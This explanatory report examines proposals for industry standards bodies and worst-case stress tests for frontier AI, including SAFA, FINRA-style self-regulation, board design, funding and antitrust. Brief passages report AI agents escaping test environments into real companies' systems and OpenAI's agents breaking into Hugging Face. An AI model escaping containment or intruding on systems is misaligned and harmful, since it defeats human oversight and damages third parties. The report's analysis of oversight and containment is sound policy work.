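# Industry-Led Security and Reliability Standards for Frontier AI Models, and Periodic Worst-Case Stress Tests

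## What industry standards and stress tests for frontier AI are

Industry standards for frontier AI are shared written requirements that the companies building the most capable AI models draft and adopt for themselves. They cover how well a model and the systems around it withstand attack, theft and misuse, and how reliably the model does its ordinary work. A stress test examines how a model and its protections perform in a severe scenario that the testers choose in advance, and the result carries consequences. So far the industry mostly has precursors to both. A dozen companies have published their own safety policies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a private body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to write shared rules, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

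A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but there is no agreed threshold for what counts. Regulators have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because developers can calculate it before any testing. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, while a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting duties at ten times that number, 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Any fixed number becomes outdated as better methods produce more capable models with the same compute. The other candidate measures are capability and company size. The choice of definition determines which developers have to undergo the tests.

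A safeguard is any measure that stops people from using a model's dangerous abilities, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, or restricting access. Most safeguards work only while the developer keeps control of the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals that file can run the model without the filters, which is why nearly every company policy lists protecting weights as a separate item.

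The term "stress test" is familiar from banking, where supervisors apply the same hypothetical recession to each bank, estimate its losses, and restrict dividends if its capital would fall short. The closest thing in AI is red-teaming, in which people act as attackers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the company policies excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), called for red-teaming to demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. Like a bank stress test, this has an adverse scenario and a pass condition, but Anthropic itself decided what counted as "realistic" and "highly unlikely" and judged the result.

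A full stress test needs an adversary specification, a written description of the attacker's aim, skill, money, time and access. It also needs good elicitation, which means testers work to bring out everything the model can do. A criminal with three months and a budget may find dangerous capabilities that testers would miss in an afternoon of half-hearted prompting.

### Policy, industry standard, formal standard, law

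People use "standard" for several different things, and the differences come down to who can change the text and what makes it bind.

A company can change its own safety policy without a vote by competitors or government agencies. Anthropic did so in 2026, though the changes may all have been sensible. It issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Version 3.1 followed in April and more clearly defined the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a change Anthropic described as minor. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for both automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons.

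An industry standard is a single text that several companies adopt, precise enough for an outsider to check whether they meet it. It binds companies through membership or contract. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it wants standards to provide shared definitions of good evidence and agreed baselines for how rigorous safeguards should be. A numerical threshold is not enough to make a company's policy a standard. xAI's policy sets a concrete one, requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, but the questions come from an internal benchmark, so outsiders cannot rerun the test and competitors cannot run it on their own models.

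Formal standards come from recognised bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards organisations, not companies. Drafts go through committees and ballots, which usually takes years. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and sets out the management system an organisation should run. An auditor can certify that a company meets it, but it does not specify how hard a model must be to misuse.

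A law binds a company whether or not it agrees, but can let the company decide what its safety policy says. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, including their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Each developer still picks its own thresholds, so the law does not create a common standard.

Companies keep their own safety frameworks separate from their legal compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that maps its practices to Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* likewise leaves legal duties to separate documents. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that Anthropic's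 compliance document is weaker than its scaling policy and that the compliance document has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally.

Recent announcements blur the terms further. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December 2026 that six companies that signed an AI accord with the White House had committed to having "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January 2027. Internal standards are company policies. The Paris call of November 2026 comes closer to an industry standard, because its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, promised to develop and follow common technical standards. But this is only a promise, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce it. Google and Meta had not signed.

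### Security and reliability

Security concerns failures that someone tries to cause, while reliability concerns accidental ones. It is a security failure if a criminal asks a model for code to break into a hospital's network, gets a refusal, and rewords the request until the model complies. If a bookkeeper asks an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer as well as write) to archive last year's invoices and it also deletes this year's, that is a reliability failure.

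An average failure rate helps measure a model's reliability but can be nearly useless for measuring its security. A model that fails once in a thousand ordinary requests might be good enough for bookkeeping, but an attacker who finds the one request that causes the failure can send it every day and share it with others.

Failures to contain a model are hard to classify as problems of either security or reliability. In 2026, AI agents under test got out of their test environments and into real companies' systems, with no human attacker directing them. This report treats containment requirements as part of security because the remedies are security measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for instance, addresses the problem with layered safeguards: isolated computers, no live internet access during frontier training, and monitoring in case the isolation fails.

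### What the companies already have

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023. A framework names dangerous capabilities and the protections a company must have in place if its models develop them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR reviewed all twelve frameworks and tallied their common elements.

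| Element | What the company undertakes | Policies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities that would call for new protections | 9 |
| Weight security | Protect the model's weights from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Prevent misuse of the model once people can use it | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Hold back a model whose safeguards are inadequate | 9 |
| Halting development | Stop developing a model until protections catch up | 8 |
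| Full elicitation | Test in a way that does not understate ability | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | State when or how often testing happens | 9 |
| Accountability | Set up internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | Revise the policy over time | 12 |

The counts overstate how much of a standard is already in place, because they record whether a passage exists, not how demanding it is. NVIDIA gets credit for weight security by committing to restrict access to essential personnel at first and to follow "rigorous security protocols". G42 gets the same credit for a series of security levels, the highest of which should withstand concerted, state-backed attempts at theft.

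A written commitment is also weak evidence of performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its second key update, cites a study that found companies inconsistent in keeping earlier voluntary commitments, and weakest on weight security. Eleven of the twelve now have a written commitment on weight security.

The tally is also out of date. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which included conditions for pausing. Calvin charges that version 3 abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. If he is right, at least one entry in the halting rows now needs a qualification.

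The harder problem is that the frameworks do not measure the same thing. Take a model that can break into reasonably well-defended company networks from start to finish without a person steering it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the cyber thresholds of the three leading developers, and on their reading this model would get three different treatments:

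- At OpenAI it reaches High, the lower of two levels. Both levels depend on what a model can do.
- At Google DeepMind it reaches the single cyber level only if it gives attackers enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.
- At Anthropic there is no cyber threshold to reach. Version 2.2 had put off setting one and version 3.0 dropped the category, although the company still runs cyber evaluations.

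An auditor could check the first with a realistic practice network. Checking the second also requires an estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from each route of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. With invented figures, 1,000 attempts a year at a 1% success rate and $10 million in damage per success come to $100 million a year. A model that doubles the success rate adds another $100 million. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether that increase is "severe scale", because the phrase gives no figure.

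Companies also measure risk against different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares it with other publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search. As public tools improve, Amazon's baseline rises and OpenAI's doesn't, so the same model could count as a serious help under OpenAI's standard and a marginal one under Amazon's. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that if each new model only has to be not much worse than the AI already available, a company can gradually come to accept a risk it would have refused at the outset. The paper also notes that companies often don't specify whether they are assuming a novice or an expert user.

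Anterola and colleagues argue that this lets a company claim much the same safety commitments as its rivals while using a weaker or less checkable trigger, which puts pressure on stricter companies to relax theirs. They propose a common minimum that any company may exceed. There is also a respectable case for waiting. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because understanding of these risks is still new and changing, and a bad number shared by everyone could be worse than several rough judgements. The attempt by Anterola and colleagues to set a common minimum gives some support to both positions. They think a cyber minimum is workable around OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold, but they found no equivalent at the other companies to OpenAI's higher level, Critical, and too little evidence on biology to defend any number.

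### The proposal, and why it became urgent

In the simplest version of the proposal, frontier developers agree on one set of requirements, worded so that outsiders can check whether they are met. At set intervals, testers subject each developer's models and safeguards to the most damaging misuse that can plausibly be expected. A developer that fails faces a consequence known in advance, such as having to hold the model back or limit who may use it until it passes a retest.

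The consequence is the biggest departure from current practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 commits the company to showing outsiders that its safeguards are sufficient, but lets the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, make the final decision on release and accept any remaining risk. The obvious objection to the scheme is that companies would write the tests they then take. Legislators could impose the same measures instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists testing and auditing among five principles for a frontier AI law.

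Industry standards and stress tests became more urgent in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said two developments had made its safety work more urgent. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The April 2025 framework had anticipated a further update before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it that same day. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, which means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By mid-September,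 OpenAI was saying publicly that it was working with its rivals on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.

Building such a scheme starts with deciding who founds the standards body, who pays for it and who gets a vote. The body then writes security and reliability requirements and chooses the worst case to test against, which means deciding how capable an attacker to assume. Testers run the test, score it and work out what it may have missed. The body also has to decide when a model must be retested and what happens if it fails, and it needs a way to check and enforce rules that its members accepted voluntarily. Readers can sensibly judge whether industry, government or both should do this work only after seeing what it involves.

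## Setting up a body to write the standards

Frontier developers already share one organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. The Forum publishes technical reports on how companies test models and build safeguards, helps pay for outside safety research, and gives its members a channel for warning each other about threats. But its reports are only advice, and it has no power to inspect models or penalise companies that ignore it.

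Most people who want something stronger have taken the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members, in this case US brokerage firms. Mark Thomas (2026) explains how it works in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Brokerage firms have to belong to it, and the industry pays for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, can add to its rules or strike them out. A firm that disagrees with a FINRA decision can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

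FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 industry governors, who must have a current or recent association with one. Congress has set up SROs for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

The brokerage industry body's authority depends heavily on compulsory membership, because a firm that dislikes a ruling can't resign and carry on trading. If an AI standards body were voluntary, a company could leave the day after failing a test.

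### From a federal plan to a private one

The companies first wanted a government-backed body. They saw the alternative in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model and the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas thinks the developers were unhappy with this improvised approach and that the government had apparently come to agree.

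In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance. Google's paper adopted FINRA's structure for a body it called a "FARO". Google also wanted the rules to cover foreign models and, in the long term, wanted each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Anthropic's paper proposed identifying frontier developers by a combination of financial triggers. OpenAI's paper argued for building on CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a company blueprint that also calls for a stronger CAISI.

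Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, followed on 14 July with an essay proposing a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body. The policy researchers Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy summarise the plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Companies would submit a model for review up to thirty days before release, and testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Hassabis wanted industry to fund the body and the federal government to supervise it, but left open whether it should be an SRO or a public-private partnership, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

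David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said in October that the time between model generations is "measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). At that pace, a thirty-day review could take up much of the time between one model and the next.

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The effort then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays reporting by The Information that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly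 opposed the process, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg opposes having any private or public entity govern AI safety across the industry and thinks each company should make sure its own products are safe. The evidence on Huang's reasons is weaker. *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), an unsigned article on the aggregator site Freedom Bunker, reports that in September he called safe deployment each company's responsibility, but he was responding to calls for a coordinated pause, not a proposal for a standards body. The same article quotes him as saying days later that if labs can't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down".

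Companies are already responsible for their own safety policies. This has some merit, because each company knows its own model best and nobody can blame a committee when something goes wrong. But outsiders can't compare the thresholds in these policies. Huang's remark about shutting labs down runs into the same difficulty, because somebody would need an agreed way to tell whether a lab had made its models safe.

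Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without the government. They were already discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. By 24 September the planned body, SAFA, had a target date of late 2026 or early 2027. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up.

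As of December 2026, SAFA is still a plan. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in early October, but no founding announcement from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic has been found, and the better-sourced reports describe only preparations. The White House accord of late September is a 308-word voluntary agreement under which each company follows safety protocols and sets up an internal team to monitor its own progress, and it did not create SAFA.

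The main designs differ as follows.

| Design | Who takes part | Who oversees it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that choose to | Member companies | Member companies |
| SAFA, as reported | Undecided | No government oversight; board undecided | Probably member companies |
| Hassabis's standards body | Volunteers at first, later any company deploying a frontier model in the US | Federal government | Industry |
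| Thomas's SRO | Every developer above a compute threshold | Board with an independent majority, under a federal agency | Compute providers, through a levy |
| Nguyen and colleagues' three-part system | Frontier companies, under multiyear access agreements | Separate institutions for specifications, testing tools and evaluations | Neutral funders for specifications, industry for testing tools |

### Who has to join

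A voluntary body can start quickly because it needs no new law. Three companies that already want common rules could agree on a text in months. But the companies that would find the rules hardest to meet are the most likely to stay out, and members then carry costs that their competitors avoid. Robinson objected that letting the labs police themselves "is no substitute for hard law" and leaves companies a lot of freedom.

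Hassabis's two stages are meant to combine the speed of a voluntary body with the reach of a compulsory one. There is also a decent technical argument for starting with the voluntary stage. Nobody has much experience running these tests at scale, and it would be rash to keep a product off the market because of a test that might turn out to be bad. But the compulsory stage requires government action, which the companies can't promise. In early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States still had no new law on the subject, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

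Thomas suggests inducements for the period in between, such as having the federal government buy AI only from companies that meet standards CAISI has approved. Early members would also get to shape norms that would probably survive if Congress later gave the body legal recognition. Neither inducement would do much to persuade a company that sells little to the government and thinks the norms are a mistake.

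A compulsory scheme needs a threshold for which organisations it covers. Thomas would start with any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and later replace this with a test of capability. He would also let the authorities designate a company case by case if it had clearly structured itself to stay below the threshold. Anthropic's financial triggers would cover companies with a lot of money, which is easier to check than capability but could miss a small company with a dangerous model. Thomas wants the criteria to include startups that develop new models, partly to give them a say in the rules.

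It also matters who can move the line. Established companies have an interest in drawing it to suit themselves, because it determines who bears the costs and who gets a vote. Thomas would therefore have the supervising agency draw it and let the SRO only advise. Under the SAFA plan, by contrast, SAFA itself would develop the criteria for deciding which models need evaluation, as 李 describes it. That may be unavoidable without a supervising agency, but SAFA could reduce the problem by giving the decision to people with no stake in any developer and publishing their reasons.

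Thomas would make foreign companies follow the rules without giving them votes or board seats, much as foreign companies list on US stock exchanges under rules they had no part in writing. His practical reason is that some of the cyber and biological testing requires security clearances, which foreign nationals can't get. Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as an arbiter of international standards, and they would reserve seats for allied governments from the start. A body could adopt both proposals, since an allied government can have a seat without its country's companies having one.

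#### Developers of open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, have the most obvious reason to object. SAFA's first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, but its standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. They would then face rules that their closed-weight competitors had written. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry this way.

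The cost of testing makes this problem worse. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals for legislation "regulatory capture" because big labs can absorb fixed costs that startups can't. He also said such rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. He was criticizing legislation, but the same cost problem applies to a private body that charges everyone the same for a test. In a hypothetical case, a $5 million test would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one.

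The labs' motives are also in question. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that he thinks many of the labs' safety views are "very genuinely held", but that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Mozilla estimated in September that the leading open-weight models were a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

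That estimate also supports including open-weight models. If the gap is about four months, a dangerous ability that SAFA's members restrict could soon appear in a model that anyone can download. Safety advocates have long made a related point about smaller models, which people can customise until few guardrails remain. Thomas answers the cost objection by arguing that a frontier threshold exempts most small developers, and that taking part costs little compared with frontier-scale training. This works for the $10 million model unless that model is dangerous, in which case the threshold is in the wrong place.

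For open-weight models, Thomas would regulate the companies that deploy them in the United States rather than the developers, who have no incentive to comply. The supervising agency could keep a public registry of models that had passed testing, and pay for the tests so that each deployer didn't have to repeat them. A company using a registered model would declare, under penalty, that it hadn't fine-tuned the model (trained it further) in a way that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous.

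This partly answers Sacks, because a business could still customise a model for its own invoices or medical records. But ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken safeguards, so an honest company might have to run its own tests before it could sign. The arrangement also depends on a public agency with legal powers, and SAFA has no equivalent. SAFA could at least give open-weight developers votes while it drafts the standards, before the standards apply to them.

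### Who sits on the board

The simplest board gives each founding company a seat. This is easy to negotiate, but it lets each company defend its own interests directly, and the board grows every time someone joins. Thomas proposes that all member developers elect the industry governors instead. A candidate who needs votes from several competitors has less reason to push a rule that suits only one of them. Thomas accepts that founders may insist on their own seats for a while, and would have the statute require a switch to elections once membership passes a set number.

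Elections do little to limit the founders' control while the body is small. Three founders who vote together in a five-member body can win every seat under simple majority rule. Some of the companies also have financial ties to each other. Google, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic. Thomas mentions voting blocs based on cross-ownership as one reason to give independent governors a majority.

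He recommends that independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three, which is less protection than it sounds. On a board of 12 independent and 10 industry governors, a majority is 12 votes, so industry governors who all vote together need only two independent governors to join them. They would still need only two if the margin were three seats, and would need three if it were four.

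Much depends on who the independent governors are and whether they stay independent. Nguyen and colleagues report concerns about "composition drift" on FINRA-style boards, where public representatives' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. A governor who hopes to work for a member company after leaving the board could pass every formal test of independence when appointed.

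Thomas's main safeguard is the way the board picks its members. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates. Each candidate would need a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent governors, so either group could block someone it opposed. The supervising agency could also veto a candidate. Only the board could remove a governor, and terms would be staggered and last more than four years. Thomas thinks the removal rule matters because, after Trump v. Slaughter, the president can remove the heads of independent federal agencies at will, but couldn't remove the governors of a private board.

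A drawback of the double majority is that it favours people nobody objects to. Thomas wants governors with judgement, political skill and experience of adversarial oversight. They would be closer to activist investors than to the winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, whom Hassabis has in mind. Activist investors make enemies, so either side could block such a candidate.

The procedure also can't choose the first board, because there are no sitting governors to vote. Thomas would have the statute name the first independent governors or set up a selection committee drawn from industry, the supervising agency, civil society and politics. SAFA's founders have been drawing up their own list. The names under discussion for its leadership included:

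- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump administration
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist

For scientific adviser, the working group considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It had not yet formally approached everyone on the list. Independence can be hard to achieve in a field this small. Christiano is among the best-known AI safety researchers, but his seat on the foundation's board would probably rule him out as a public governor under a strict reading of FINRA's definition. The seat would be less of a problem if he were an adviser with no vote.

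Nguyen and colleagues argue that the industry needs a neutral outside convener, even though it can supply most of the money and staff itself. They would bring in a small coalition to draft the blueprint with the companies and the government, including a research institution that defence officials trust, a civil-society technology group, and specialists in benchmarks and measurement. This would be slower than letting three companies choose the first board, and someone would still have to choose the coalition, but the people the board will oversee wouldn't pick its first members.

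#### Two kinds of capture

People who warn about capture, where an oversight body comes to serve the companies it oversees, often fear opposite outcomes. Robinson worries that companies writing their own rules will make them too easy. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI. Sacks worries that the biggest companies will back rules so expensive that nobody else can meet them. A body could do both by writing tests that are very expensive to take but easy to pass.

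An independent majority is some defence against either outcome. Electing seats and having outsiders decide the membership line make it harder to write rules against smaller competitors, but don't protect a rule that every member would like to weaken. On weak rules, Thomas replies that members want their rivals scrutinised, and since each rule costs some companies more than others, some company will always gain from enforcing it. That seems right for a rule that only one company struggles to meet. It is less convincing where the whole industry finds a rule expensive, as it might with strong protection against the theft of model weights. For those cases Thomas relies on the supervising agency, which SAFA would not have.

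### Who pays

Membership dues are the obvious way to fund a private body, because they are easy to collect and the companies can afford them. But the companies would then be paying for judgements about themselves. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit-rating agencies. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies to rate them, and this arrangement undermined public trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis.

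The comparison with rating agencies is fair, but it combines two problems. A bond issuer pays the agency that rates it, and it can switch to another agency if it expects a better rating there. A single standards body removes the second problem if membership is compulsory, because companies have nowhere else to go. FINRA takes industry money on those terms. If membership is voluntary, a similar problem returns because a company can stop paying and leave. If one of three founders supplied a third of the budget, the staff would know that an unfavorable finding could lose them that money.

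Nguyen and colleagues would therefore have each company sign a multiyear agreement covering both its payments and the evaluators' access to its models, including unreleased internal ones, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. When they wrote, companies granted access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. SAFA's founders could sign such an agreement without any new law.

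Thomas would collect the money further up the supply chain, through an assessment on companies that provide computing power. Those companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so everyone who uses AI on American infrastructure would contribute, including those running foreign and open-weight models. Congress would set the assessment's minimum and maximum rates as percentages of spending on compute, to prevent anyone from underfunding the body and to limit its growth.

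A levy on compute spending looks affordable. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. If compute spending were $100 billion a year (an invented round figure), a 0.2% levy would raise $200 million, enough to employ 200 such engineers if none of the money went to running tests. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would still pay a lot because they sell computing power as well as build models, but they couldn't threaten to withhold the money if the law fixed the rate. However, a levy needs a statute, so it wouldn't help a body meant to open in early 2027.

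The strictest answer to the credit-rating objection is to keep industry money out of the standards. Nguyen and colleagues divide the work into three parts with separate funding. Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and only neutral, non-industry money would pay for them. Companies could pay for infrastructure, the shared tools that evaluators use to run tests and compare results, through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which builds benchmarks. Evaluations would go to institutions with a record of serving the public interest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest, for example, pairing RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

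This split targets the most harmful kind of influence. A company that pays for a test computer gains little if someone else decides what counts as passing. But Nguyen and colleagues don't say who the neutral funders would be. Thomas regards congressional appropriations as unstable, and a charity would bring its own views about AI. The split does make the search for funders easier, because writing specifications should cost much less than testing every frontier model. It is also unclear whether people the industry doesn't pay would know enough to write good specifications, since much of the expertise is inside the companies.

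### Who drafts and who approves

The usual argument for industry drafting is that company engineers know the systems and can write rules faster than a government agency. Thomas accepts this but would not let the companies write the rules alone. Full-time technical staff who answer to the board would write them, with engineers on loan from member companies to keep the staff's knowledge current. The board would approve or reject drafts but not write its own. A separate enforcement staff would check compliance, so that nobody had to judge the quality of their own test.

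He would also have each developer designate safety officers. The officers from all the companies would form a standing committee that could warn the board directly about new risks. He takes the idea from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the SRO for the electricity grid, which has a similar committee of technical experts. Officers might need a licence from the SRO to sign off on a required evaluation. The licence would make them personally accountable. They could also take it to another employer, which could make it easier for them to refuse to sign.

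Drafters will sometimes need information that the government keeps secret, such as what a hostile state is trying to build. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group with security clearances inside the intelligence community pass on what the test designers need, without letting the government write the tests. Results would be released at three levels: unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want all this in place before the first classified finding, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has set limits on it. The body would also need strong security, because its access to unreleased models from every leading developer would make it one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world.

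An industry body has little reason to keep improving its rules once it has satisfied its critics. Thomas points out that the best strategy for an SRO under no pressure is to write one set of rules and stop. In his design, the supervising agency applies pressure because it can write a rule itself if the SRO fails to. SAFA would need another source of pressure, such as a founding charter under which every standard expires after a fixed period unless the board renews or replaces it. The board would then have to make a decision about each standard before it expired, though the result might not be a better standard.

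The voting rule for approving a standard also matters. If every founder has to agree, the standard will probably be one that none of them finds demanding, because the three companies already differ even on whether to have a threshold for cyberattacks. A simple majority would let two companies impose a rule on the third, which might then leave. Final approval by a board with an independent majority avoids some of these problems, although a company can still leave if membership is voluntary.

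A company may also help draft standards and then not adopt them. In December 2026 several AI companies helped draft ten principles on AI that King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace. According to Freedom Bunker, none of the companies formally signed the principles, which had no reporting requirement or enforcement. A standards body could avoid this by having each company sign a contract, before drafting begins, to follow whatever the board approves.

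Government approval is the remaining option. In Thomas's full design, the supervising agency must approve every rule before it takes effect, and this approval would allow the rules to bind companies by law. He suggests that, in the meantime, a voluntary body could write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI. SAFA's founders could do this even without formal oversight, and it would give outsiders some assurance that someone other than the members had read the guidelines.

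### Antitrust

Competitors who agree on common rules can break antitrust law. US law forbids companies to conspire to restrict trade, and an agreement to hold back any model that fails a shared test is partly an agreement among rivals about when to release products. Even if the members had excellent safety reasons, a competitor that the agreement kept out of the market could sue.

Companies can use a standards body to shut out competing products. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code, and the plastic lost by four votes. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled in Allied Tube v. Indian Head that the steel makers' campaign was not immune from antitrust liability. If companies that sell access to closed models passed a standard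 that open-weight models couldn't meet, they might face a similar complaint and would have to show that the standard rested on evidence of risk. This is another reason for the body to have independent governors and publish its reasoning.

The legal risk depends on what the members agree to do. Common definitions and test methods are fairly ordinary work for a standards body, and most of SAFA's reported functions are of this kind. Agreements on release dates or the pace of development carry more legal risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to unchecked growth in capabilities. The article also reports him saying that governments may need to help arrange the discussions and grant limited antitrust exemptions.

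Thomas proposes that Congress write an antitrust exception for safety coordination into the law that creates the SRO. Until then, he argues, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. This would not require Congress, but it would need support from the same White House whose draft order on an AI regulator stalled. An exemption that covered test methods, incident reports and conditions for release would protect most of what a standards body needs to do. It should exclude prices, customers and wages, which the companies have no safety reason to discuss.

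## Writing the security requirements

The people drafting a security standard have to turn a widely accepted goal, such as preventing theft of a model's weights, into a clause that an auditor can check. "Strong protection" is too vague to check. A usable clause specifies which copies of the weights it covers, which attackers they must withstand, and what the company must show.

### What has to be protected

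The weights are the obvious place to start, because stealing a model is much cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), put the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million and the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The weights are also easier to guard than most of a lab's secrets, because they take up terabytes and most people who use them never need to read the whole file.

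But a company keeps copies of the weights in several places. RAND considers five: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that customers run themselves. Strong security on the public service achieves little if a research server holds a poorly protected copy. In a talk, *Security*, someone who helped write a later draft standard said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

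A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, so a security requirement that takes effect only at release would start too late. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists internal misuse, theft and harmful autonomous action as risks during internal deployment.

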